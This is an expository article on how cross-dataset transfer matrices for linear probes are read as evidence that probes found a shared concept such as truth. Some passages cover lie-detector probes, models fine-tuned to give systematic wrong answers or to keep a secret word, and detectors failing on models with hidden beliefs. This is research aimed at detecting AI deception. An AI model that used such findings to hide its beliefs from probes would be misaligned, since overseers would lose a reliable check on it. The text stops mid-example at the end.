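# Cross-dataset transfer matrices as evidence that two probes found the same concept

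## Probes, their directions and the transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of how well classifiers trained on each of several datasets perform on the others. In the study of neural networks, these are usually probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity to predict some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true. The scores alone are not enough to establish whether the network represents the property in one way or several, though researchers often take good scores between datasets as evidence that all the probes found a single representation, and poor scores as evidence that there are several.

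### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can treat an activation as a vector *x*, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, each activation has 2,048 numbers.

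To build a dataset for a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves one activation per text, from a chosen layer and token. The choice of token depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, wanted to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, so the activation came from the last token of the prompt, before the model produced an answer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied true and false statements and used the activation at the punctuation mark ending each statement, where the model appears to collect information about the whole statement.

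Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what the layers inside a network do. Such a probe gives every number in the activation a weight and adds up the results:

*w·x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

This sum is the probe's score for *x*. If the score exceeds some threshold, the probe classifies the text as positive (true, say), and otherwise as negative. The weight vector *w* is the probe direction. The score measures how far *x* lies along *w*, so two activations that differ only at right angles to *w* get the same score. Training a probe doesn't change the model. High accuracy therefore shows that a very simple classifier can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

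### Two ways to fit a direction

The simplest way to choose *w* is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive examples. The result is the class difference δ, and a probe that uses δ as its direction is a difference-of-means probe. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a typical application, subtracts the mean activation for deployment-like prompts from the mean for test-like prompts at every layer, then scores the resulting directions on a different dataset.

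Logistic regression is the more common method. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(*w·x* + *b*)), and adjusts *w* and the offset *b* to maximize the probability of the correct labels. Unlike the difference of means, it accounts for noise. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and true statements exceeded false ones on average by 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so that the class difference δ is (2, 1). Suppose also that within each class the two dimensions are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The second dimension then predicts the label poorly, and logistic regression gives it little weight, finding a direction proportional to (2, 0.25). More generally, Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ.

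So two probes trained on identical data can point in different directions, and in practice the angle between them may be large. Kazei fitted both kinds of probe to activations that preceded either a refusal or a wrong answer, and found that their directions were 63 degrees apart.

The correction for noise helps on new examples from the same dataset, where the noise has the same shape. On another dataset the noise may have a different shape, and then there is no particular reason to apply the correction. Marks and Tegmark therefore used it only when they tested a difference-of-means probe on its own dataset, so the own-dataset scores and the transfer scores in their tables come from slightly different classifiers. In their larger models, the plain difference of means transferred about as well as logistic regression. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that this method did as well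 or better in a related task, carrying a probe over from one model to another.

### Scoring a probe at home and away

Accuracy, the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly, is an awkward measure of transfer because it depends on the threshold. If the activations in a second dataset all lie a little further along *w*, a probe may label every statement true and get half of them wrong, even though it still scores each true statement above each false one.

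AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem because it depends only on the ranking. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three true statements score 5, 3 and 2, and two false ones score 4 and 1, the true statement scores higher in four of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A probe that orders every pair correctly gets 1, one that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that orders every pair incorrectly gets 0.

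An own-dataset score comes from training a probe on one part of a dataset and testing it on another. The parts must be separate because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly, even if the labels are random. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80 per cent of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20. Kazei used cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and using each part once as the test set. A transfer score comes from taking a probe trained on one dataset, the source, and testing it on a different dataset, the target, without further training.

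### Reading a matrix

The scores below are invented. The first dataset contains statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the second contains number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", and the third contains city statements with the word "not" inserted. In all three, the label is whether the statement is true. Each row is a source dataset, each column is a target dataset, and each entry is an AUROC.

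| Source ↓ / Target → | Cities | Numbers | Negated cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cities** | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| **Numbers** | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| **Negated cities** | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The diagonal holds each probe's score on its own dataset. All three scores are high, so in each dataset some direction separates true statements from false ones. The diagonal score for the negated cities is 0.97, so a lack of linear information about the label in those activations can't explain why a probe trained on another dataset does badly there.

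In the top row, the probe trained on cities scores 0.91 on statements about numbers, though it was trained without any. This means it ranks the true statement above the false one in 91 of every 100 true–false pairs, nearly as good as the probe trained on numbers, which scores 0.96. The next cell is 0.12, far below the score of around 0.5 expected from a probe that had learned nothing relevant. Here the probe ranks the false statement above the true one in 88 of every 100 pairs, so reversing the sign of its direction would make it a rather good classifier of negated statements. It might, for instance, respond to whether a city and a country belong together, which goes with truth in the first dataset and with falsehood in the third.

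The numbers probe scores 0.74 on cities, which need not match the cities probe's 0.91 on numbers. The numbers probe's 0.58 on negated cities is slightly better than chance and could be luck in a small dataset. In the bottom row, the negated-cities probe ranks ordinary city statements mostly in reverse (0.31) and number comparisons close to randomly (0.55).

Averaging the scores in such a table can be very misleading. The probe in the top row transfers very well to one dataset, but its predictions are reversed on the other. Its two transfer scores average about 0.52, which makes it look as if the probe does not transfer at all.

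Scores below 0.5 occur in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and genuine answers. The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99.

The layout varies between papers. *U-Space* (2026), which compares five methods for detecting a model's uncertainty, puts sources in rows and targets in columns, as this report does. Marks and Tegmark put the training data along the horizontal axis, so a reader needs to check a table's orientation before interpreting a difference between transfer from dataset A to dataset B and transfer from B to A.

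### From scores to a shared concept

The usual argument from a transfer matrix is that a probe might succeed on its own dataset by exploiting some quirk of that dataset, but the quirk would not help it on other datasets. If the probe also succeeds on those, the argument goes, it must have found something more general, and the natural candidate is the concept that the labels name. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which trains probes to predict how many tokens a model has left to write, makes the first half of this argument. According to the paper, a probe that fits only the lengths typical of its training set should fail on a dataset with different lengths, so transfer tests whether the probe has learned something beyond those lengths.

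An early and influential transfer matrix came from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method finds a direction without labels by searching for one that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. To show that the direction was related to truth and not to some peculiarity of a dataset, they trained and tested on every pair of ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Accuracy was often as high on other datasets as on the training dataset. Directions found on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on the other datasets, 0.6 points above the average for training and testing on the same dataset. They concluded that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation related to truth. The scoring weakens this evidence. Without labels, there is no way to determine which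 end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set. As a result, no cell could fall below 50 per cent, and an inversion like the 0.12 above would have counted as a success.

The following year Marks and Tegmark used transfer as one of three lines of evidence that language models represent truth along a direction. They were responding to critics who had pointed out that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". First, they plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that true and false statements formed separate clusters. Second, they showed that in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 per cent accuracy, although the two datasets have no subject matter in common. Third,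 they altered activations along the probe direction, which changed whether the model classified statements as true or false. They also included datasets in which the likelier wording was false.

Later work has often relied more heavily on transfer results. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) fitted a probe for the direction of cause and effect on one benchmark and obtained transfer scores of 0.844 and 0.913 on another. It concluded from its transfer tests that the probe had found an abstract causal signal and not a lexical artifact. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found strong transfer across 16 datasets and similar probe directions, and inferred that models encode "machineness" along a shared direction.

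A more guarded use appeared in July 2026 in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026). Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", then used linear probes to check that the word could be decoded from the activations. They recorded activations in four situations, or capture regimes, in which a copy might hint at its word, be told to reveal it, recite neutral text, or think about the word silently. Combining these regimes with two styles of training and two mixtures of training data gives sixteen datasets, and so a 16 × 16 matrix for each layer tested. Chance accuracy is 20 per cent because there are five words. Bersia and Gaintseva concluded from the high accuracies off the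 diagonal that the probes do not merely exploit the peculiarities of one regime or one style of training.

That is a smaller claim than the discovery of a concept, and the design suits it better. But for any one style and mixture, the activations in all four regimes came from the same five copies. A copy may have its own stable signature, a possibility Bersia and Gaintseva raise about their other probes, and a probe that detected this signature would predict the right word in every regime. Transfer between training styles is stronger evidence because the copies differ between styles.

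Researchers are just as ready to conclude from poor transfer scores that probes found different things. Kazei trained probes to predict correct answers on three question sets and tested them across the sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept 81 per cent of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, and Kazei concludes that the model has a general correctness signal. Transfer collapsed in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, which Kazei takes to mean that those probes had found something specific to one dataset.

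Neuroscientists used the same design, and faced the same problems of interpretation, well before language models. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) proposed the name in its title for studies that train a classifier on brain activity in one setting and test it in another, for example on the sight of an object and then on its sound. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that success is evidence that the brain region represents the object in a way that abstracts from the senses. Their review also describes two results that call for caution. In 2008 Dinstein and colleagues could tell from one region which hand movement a person was making or watching, but a classifier trained on performed movements failed on watched ones, as if the region used separate codes. Two years later Oosterhof and colleagues obtained transfer between performed and observed actions in that region,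 perhaps because they selected the measurements better. A classifier can also transfer by detecting attention, if one object attracts more of it than another both when seen and when heard. Kaplan and colleagues advised researchers to report transfer in both directions, and to treat the best score within a single setting as a "soft ceiling" on what to expect across settings.

A worry similar to theirs about attention applies to a recent transfer matrix for lying. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies from a small language model about geography, science and history, with twelve facts in each subject, and trained a probe on each subject. All nine cells of the matrix were 1.000. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected only the fiction-game prompt would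 have produced the same nine numbers. The matrix is therefore compatible with both a general representation of deception and simple detection of the prompt, even though the usual argument would count it as the strongest possible evidence for the former. This leaves open what a transfer matrix can show about the concept behind the labels.

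## What it would mean for two probes to have found the same concept

To claim that two probes found the same concept is to claim at least one of four things:

1. *Parallel directions.* The two weight vectors point the same way.
2. *A shared readout.* A single direction separates positive from negative examples in both datasets.
3. *A shared property.* The scores of both probes follow one property, such as truth, and continue to follow it in examples where its rivals, such as how likely the text is, no longer go along with it.
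4. *A shared role.* Moving activations along either direction changes the model's later computation in the same way.

A good transfer score is direct evidence of a shared readout, because it shows that the source probe's direction works on both datasets. Researchers usually want to establish a shared property, and those who hope to control a model with a probe direction also need to establish a shared role.

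### How the four claims relate

Two probes with exactly parallel directions rank all activations identically. If each does well on its own dataset, each also does as well on the other dataset as the probe trained there, so there is a shared readout. Probes with nearly parallel directions can still fail to transfer. Suppose that in dataset B the first dimension of an activation is the label plus a large amount of noise *n*, and the second is −10*n*. A probe with the direction (1, 0.1) cancels the noise and classifies perfectly. A probe trained on dataset A might have the direction (1, 0), less than six degrees away, and do little better than chance on B.

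Two datasets can also share a readout without their probes having parallel directions. If truth shifts only the first dimension in A and only the second in B, and the other dimension is constant in each, the probes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and neither transfers. Yet (1, 1) separates the classes perfectly in both datasets. Finding a direction that works on both is therefore a fairly weak result, weaker than finding that a probe trained on one dataset alone works on the other.

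Two probes that track truth across all the texts in question must each sort both datasets, so a shared property implies a shared readout. Probes can share a readout without sharing a property if a rival property correlates with the label in both datasets, as the fiction-game prompt did in Nyoma's data on lying. Probes can also have parallel directions without sharing a property. A model might use one dimension for truth when it processes factual statements and for sentiment when it processes film reviews, in which case a truth probe and a sentiment probe would be parallel and transfer perfectly. A model might also store the same information in two dimensions, and if each probe found a different copy, they would track the same property with perpendicular directions.

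Even together, these three don't establish a shared role, since two probes could be parallel, work on both datasets and track truth without error while the model used neither direction.

A shared role implies none of the other three claims. Suppose later layers respond to the first dimension of an activation and ignore the second. A true statement raises the first dimension by 1 in both datasets, but it raises the second by 5 in A and lowers it by 5 in B. Difference-of-means probes then have the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5). Steering with either direction, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs, has the same effect on the output. But the directions are 157 degrees apart, and each probe mostly ranks false statements above true ones on the other's dataset. If the first dimension is noisy enough, no single direction separates true from false statements well in both datasets.

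### The inference, premise by premise

When researchers conclude from a good transfer score that two probes found the same concept, they argue roughly as follows, where probe A is the one trained on dataset A:

1. Probe A sorts dataset B better than a suitable baseline.
2. The best explanation is one internal variable that varies with the label in both datasets.
3. That variable is the concept that the labels name.

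Therefore both probes found that concept.

Premise 1 is a measurement, so the possible objection is to its baseline of 0.5. Beating that baseline means little if a classifier given only the wording of the texts, rather than the activations, also beats it.

A critic can reply to premise 2 that probe A's direction combines several variables, one of which separates the examples in dataset A and another those in dataset B. There may also be no single variable to find. The essay *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* treats a one-to-one match between a model's internal variables and states such as strategic deception as only one possibility, and the general relation between them as an open problem.

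The objection to premise 3 is that the variable may be another property that happens to correlate with the label in both datasets.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the premises concern only what probe A responds to. The classes in dataset B may differ in several ways, and probe B may have learned a different one, so the argument also requires at least probe B's transfer score on dataset A.

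Conversely, a poor transfer score does not establish that the model represents two concepts. When probe A fails on dataset B, even though probe B can read the label there, the argument for two concepts assumes that probe A would have found any variable the model uses for the concept in both datasets, and so would have succeeded. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference flawed, because a general direction may exist that the probe failed to discover. Probe A may have settled on a confounder that was easier to read, or it may have found the shared variable but noise in B obscured it. Even if there are two variables, both may carry the same property, like the two stored copies above. That would be one concept if the standard is a shared property, but two if the standard is parallel directions.

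### Creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys

The difficulty with premise 3 is an old one in philosophy. Quine (1951) observed in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same creatures but differ in meaning. The set of things a term is true of is its extension, and terms with the same extension are coextensive.

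Suppose one probe is trained on sentences about mammals and another on sentences about birds and insects, with labels for whether the animal has a heart. If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then labels for having a kidney would be identical, and so would every number in the transfer matrix. Adding datasets about reptiles or fish would raise confidence that the probes had found something general, but would not help determine whether it was having a heart or having a kidney.

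The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* gives a starker case, a world in which all spheres, and nothing else, weigh exactly one gram. Being a sphere is still a different property from weighing a gram, since a heavier sphere seems possible. One proposed remedy, which the encyclopedia traces to David Lewis, is to count two properties as identical only if they belong to all the same things, possible as well as actual. Researchers who work with text can apply a modest version of this remedy by writing about an invented creature that has a heart and no kidneys, then checking how the probe scores the text.

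Some pairs of concepts, such as "triangle" and "closed three-sided shape", apply to exactly the same figures in every possible case. A network might recognize these figures by counting angles or by counting sides, and if it never miscounted, no choice of examples would reveal which. One would have to intervene on the network's computation and see what changed.

Truth can be separated from some of the other concepts that a probe might have found instead. In the table below, the character is a flat-earther whom the model plays on request and who otherwise agrees with the default assistant. The third statement is a myth that we assume most text repeats.

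| Statement | True? | Does the default assistant believe it? | Does the character believe it? | Does most text agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Earth is a globe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bats are blind | No | No | No | Yes |
| A mayor replaced last week is still in office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most truth datasets consist largely of statements like the first and obviously false counterparts, for which all four columns agree. Even perfect transfer between such datasets is therefore compatible with every column. The other rows are informative because in each of them at least one column differs from the rest.

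The column a researcher should want depends on what the probe is for. A detector of factual errors should follow truth, whereas a lie detector should follow what the model takes to be true, including its mistakes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) aim for the latter in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They define the model's default belief as the stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. Their tests distinguish default belief from a character's belief and from likelihood. But they discard every question the assistant gets wrong, so a probe could pass all of their tests by following either truth or default belief.

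*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) separates two of the columns by holding truth fixed. It compares false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as Darwin on the luminiferous ether, with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. If a probe scores the accepted statements higher, truth can't explain the difference, though Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might respond to coherence or likelihood.

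### Can labelled data isolate truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that it is unusually hard to rule out other properties that a probe might track instead of truth. All classifiers can pick up accidental cues. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may label a cow on sand as a camel. The usual fix is to add more varied photographs. With truth, however, researchers can train and test only on sentences they can label with confidence. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and claims about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment, even though we ultimately want to use the probe on sentences whose truth we don't know.

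Many properties coincide, or nearly coincide, with truth on the sentences that researchers can label. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that better data can rule out some of these, but that ruling out all of them would make reliable labeling impossible. Labeling mistakes add to the problem. One dataset mislabels as true the statement that humans have five senses, and a probe for common belief would match that label where a probe for truth might not.

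Some items on the list are harder to rule out than others. Negated statements are easy to label, so a researcher can test directly whether a probe fails on them. Obscure facts from a reference table can be used to separate truth from common belief. But no labelled test can distinguish "true and verifiable" from truth, because any example with a trustworthy label is verifiable. The critique therefore applies most strongly to the step from questions that humans can check to questions that they can't.

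The method of Burns and colleagues escapes this restriction because it needs no labels, only that the scores of a statement and its negation, read as probabilities, add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that consistency doesn't single out truth. For any statement *x* and any property *P*, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(*x* ∧ *P*(*x*)) + Pr(¬*x* ∨ ¬*P*(*x*)) = 1,

since the second proposition is simply the denial of the first. The formula proves somewhat less than it seems to. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would apply that same test to the negated statement, and would not compute the denial of its first answer. If *x* is true but obscure, then neither *x* nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, the two scores add up to 0, and the method penalizes the direction. Their other example, "believed by most people", survives this objection. Wherever most people have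 a view, they believe either the statement or its negation, and the scores add up to 1 as required.

A probe may also give accurate labels without tracking what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them. Training could produce a probe like this because it rewards accurate labels however the probe arrives at them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for an activation pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The reversed forecasts fail the second condition, because the uncle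 buys shares on his own forecasts instead. A transfer score is evidence only about the first condition.

Levinstein and Herrmann still leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question. Tracking the truth could help a system predict text, much as it helped humans survive. Their sequel, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes conditions for belief. It also takes seriously the hypothesis that models track the truth, but allows that they may not meet those conditions.

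One reply to the critique is that a probe can only find variables that the model computes, and most of the gerrymandered properties on the list would be of little use to a model. This is a reason to doubt that a probe has found "believed by person X" for an arbitrary X, but it does little to rule out common belief, which is probably more useful than truth for predicting what people write.

Another reply is to design data that rules out the rivals one at a time. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on data in which truth ran against likelihood and obedience to instructions. The probe did well where many earlier ones had failed, though they expect that further confounders remain. Behaviour can also support the case for beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts the model's responses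 to new prompts. For highly capable models, it does so well enough that "belief" is a useful description. This makes it more reasonable to look for an internal counterpart, but doesn't show which direction, if any, it lies along. Existing detectors still fall well short. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested them on 13 models trained to hold verified hidden beliefs, and the performance of every activation-based detector dropped sharply.

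### Quirky models

The most direct way to find out which of two properties a probe tracks is to train a model in which the two properties differ. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each of eight language models separately on twelve sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 quirky models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, when "Bob" appears in an addition problem, the model is supposed to accept a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit increased by one. When "Bob" appears in a question about whether a city is a regional capital, the model is supposed to answer yes if the city is the largest in its region.

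Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts alone. On these prompts, the correct answer is the same as the model's upcoming output, so the labels fit both equally well. On Bob's prompts, the two differ when Bob and Alice disagree. On those questions, a probe that tracks the correct answer should approach an AUROC of 1, and a probe that tracks the output should approach 0.

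In the middle layers the probes mostly followed the correct answer, even as the model went on to give Bob's wrong one. Mallen and colleagues express the result as a share of a gap:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in his prompts, when it is tested against the correct labels. The best method appends each of the two possible answers to the question and fits a logistic regression to the resulting pair of activations. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

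A harder test used Alice's easiest quarter of questions for training and Bob's hardest quarter for testing, to imitate a case where humans can check only the simple answers. The same method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between the average floor of 0.53 and the average ceiling of 0.87, which means an AUROC a little under 0.8. Recovery ranged from 40 per cent for science questions to 92 per cent for questions about which hemisphere a city is in. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the easy-to-hard test on networks of a different architecture, and its probes scored above 0.70.

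When Mallen and colleagues moved probes trained on Bob's answers to Alice's prompts, the probes did not follow the output either. The models thus seem to represent both characters' answers, whichever one they are about to give. In later layers, though, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes switched to following the output. The correct answer was still readable from Bob's prompts in the final layer, where a probe trained on them with correct labels scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. But training on Alice's prompts didn't reliably produce a direction that could read it from Bob's. So the layer, as well as the dataset, can determine which of two properties a probe tracks.

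The experiments give good evidence that, in the middle layers, most of these probes do not track what the model is about to write. They can't show whether a probe tracks "the correct answer" or "the answer Alice would give", because Alice is always right and the two never differ. Mallen and colleagues also note that their light fine-tuning may have created unusually clean representations, since the model did not have to fit them alongside large amounts of other knowledge. They add that an ordinary model is unlikely to permanently store every character's opinions.

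Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the models used the directions the probes found. At a chosen layer, they reversed each activation's component along the probe direction and measured how the answers changed. Difference-of-means directions had a much larger effect than those from logistic regression. Yet the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where difference-of-means probes transferred best. They suggest that errors introduced there may build up over the remaining layers and blur the result. Taken at face value, though, the pattern means that the directions that track the truth most reliably are not the ones that most affect the answer.

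### When there is no yes-or-no answer

Unlike the single-variable directions considered so far, a trained probe's direction mixes variables, because fitting picks up anything that helps predict the labels. Suppose that truth shifts one dimension in every dataset, a second dimension only in dataset A, and a third only in dataset B. The two probes might then have the directions (*a*, *b*, 0) and (*a*, 0, *b*), where *a* is the weight on the general part and *b* the weight on the specific part. The cosine of the angle between them is *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²). This is 0.9 when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, 0.5 when the weights are equal, and 0.1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Because the cosine changes smoothly with the weights, no particular value marks the point where two concepts become one.

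The transfer score need not change with the cosine. If the activations in B don't vary along the second dimension, the specific part of probe A adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking depends only on the general part. If truth stands out clearly enough from the noise there, probe A sorts B perfectly even when the cosine is 0.1. The same probe might fail on a third dataset where the second dimension varied for some unrelated reason.

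Whether the probes in this example found the same concept may depend on the criterion. They share a readout, but their directions are far from parallel, and whether they track the same property depends on which further texts one includes. Ying and colleagues think that real truth probes are mixtures of this kind, and report evidence that general and specific truth directions coexist in the same models. Classifying directions by their role can group the cases differently again. In their experiments, steering along specific directions improved the models' answers, while steering along a general one made them slightly worse. Quine raised a similar doubt about meanings, writing that even if we grant that they exist, it is not clear when we have two and when we have one.

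## What a transfer score measures

A probe can separate another dataset's two classes perfectly even when its direction is almost at right angles to that of the dataset's own probe. If the activations in each class are normally distributed, we can calculate when this happens, because the transfer score depends only on the source probe's direction, the difference between the target's class means, and how the target's activations vary within each class.

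### From a direction to an AUROC

Take a probe with direction *w* and apply it to a target dataset. It turns each activation *x* into one number, *w·x*, so the target's two classes become two heaps of scores along a line. If δ is the target's class difference, the centres of the heaps lie *w*·δ apart. Let Σ be the target's within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations vary around the mean of their own class, averaged over the two classes. The scores within a class then have variance *w*ᵀΣ*w*, and their spread is the square root of that. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap divided by the spread:

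*s* = *w*·δ / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

AUROC is the chance that the score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one is above zero. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), so does this difference. Its mean is *w*·δ. Its variance is 2*w*ᵀΣ*w*, because the variances of two independent draws add up. Hence

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a ratio of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. A ratio of −1 gives 0.24.

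The formula is a textbook result from signal detection theory. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) apply it to probe transfer to explain why AUROC rises almost linearly with the Mahalanobis cosine. They state it for balanced classes, but AUROC doesn't depend on the balance as long as Σ weights the two classes equally. Assuming a bell curve is reasonable because each score is a sum of thousands of numbers. Ying and colleagues checked this assumption on three models and 24 datasets. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is and equals zero for a bell curve, was within 0.5 of zero in 73 per cent of cases.

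The assumption fails when only some of the texts contain the information the probe detects. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyzes this case for probes that detect demographic information such as gender. Suppose three texts in ten contain a marker, like "he" or "she", and the other seven produce activations midway between the two classes. Even if the direction separates the marked texts perfectly, the AUROC can't exceed 0.755. A mediocre transfer score may therefore come from testing an excellent direction on a target dataset where most texts contain no sign of their label.

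Near the top of its scale, AUROC changes little even when the separation between classes changes a lot. A probe whose signal-to-noise ratio *s* fell from 8 to 4 would still score 0.998, and Hai and Li measured separations between 8 and 40 on sentences with explicit markers. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes as large an increase in *s* as going from 0.5 to 0.78. For this reason, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) converted each AUROC back into a signal-to-noise ratio, *s* = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), when it moved probes for harmful requests from one model to its successors. It then used these ratios to measure how much of the separation remained.

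In the formula for *s*, both δ and Σ come from the target. The source dataset affects the score only through the direction of *w*. Doubling *w* changes nothing, and reversing it only flips the AUROC, for example from 0.12 to 0.88. Any training data that led to the same *w* would produce the same row of the matrix. So the score measures how well one direction separates the target's classes, but doesn't show why. The direction doesn't even have to come from training. As a baseline for their quirky models, Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions, chose each one's sign so that it scored at least 0.5 on the source dataset, and recorded its score on the target. Directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common.

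### The best direction at home

On any dataset, one direction achieves the highest *s*. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the best direction is δ, which runs from one class mean to the other. If the noise is uneven, we can rescale the space until it is even, take the direction between the means there, and convert it back to the original coordinates. This gives Σ⁻¹δ, known as Fisher's discriminant, which achieves *s* = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

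Logistic regression approximates the Fisher discriminant of its source dataset, and a difference-of-means probe uses the source's δ without correction. When Ying and colleagues used the exact Fisher discriminant instead of logistic regression as the reference direction for a target, their results changed little. But how closely the two match depends on the penalty on large weights, which most implementations apply and papers often mention only in passing. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* points out that on balanced and centred data, a heavier penalty pulls logistic regression away from Σ⁻¹δ and towards δ. If there is no penalty and a line can separate the classes completely, logistic regression converges to a third direction, which leaves the widest gap between them.

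The probe that scores best on the source can score worse than another probe on the target. In the earlier example, δ = (2, 1) and the noise is uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The Fisher direction scores 0.93 there and the difference of means scores 0.89. If the target has the same δ but noise variances of 4 and 1, the Fisher direction from the source scores 0.77 and the difference of means scores 0.80. The Fisher direction does worse because its correction for the source noise puts more weight on the first dimension, which is the noisier one in the target.

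Real probes show the same trade-off. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* moved in small steps from a Fisher-style direction to the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, the last step lowered the AUROC on the probe's own model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. The hardest test by Mallen and colleagues was transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. There, an explicit Fisher discriminant recovered 60 per cent of the gap, compared with 68 for logistic regression and 69 for the difference of means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical answers, labelled correct or incorrect, and tested them on the same kind of material in other styles. The two methods did about equally well overall, but the difference of means was ahead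 by 0.07 on average on answers written in the shorthand of clinical notes. A low transfer score can therefore result partly from the fitting method, so it makes sense to compute the matrix with both.

### Two probes with one component in common

Suppose activations have three coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1, so that logistic regression and the difference of means agree. The first coordinate carries truth. In dataset A the true statements also happen to be longer, which shows up in the second coordinate, and in dataset B they happen to be more formal, which shows up in the third:

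δ_A = (2, 2, 0), δ_B = (2, 0, 2).

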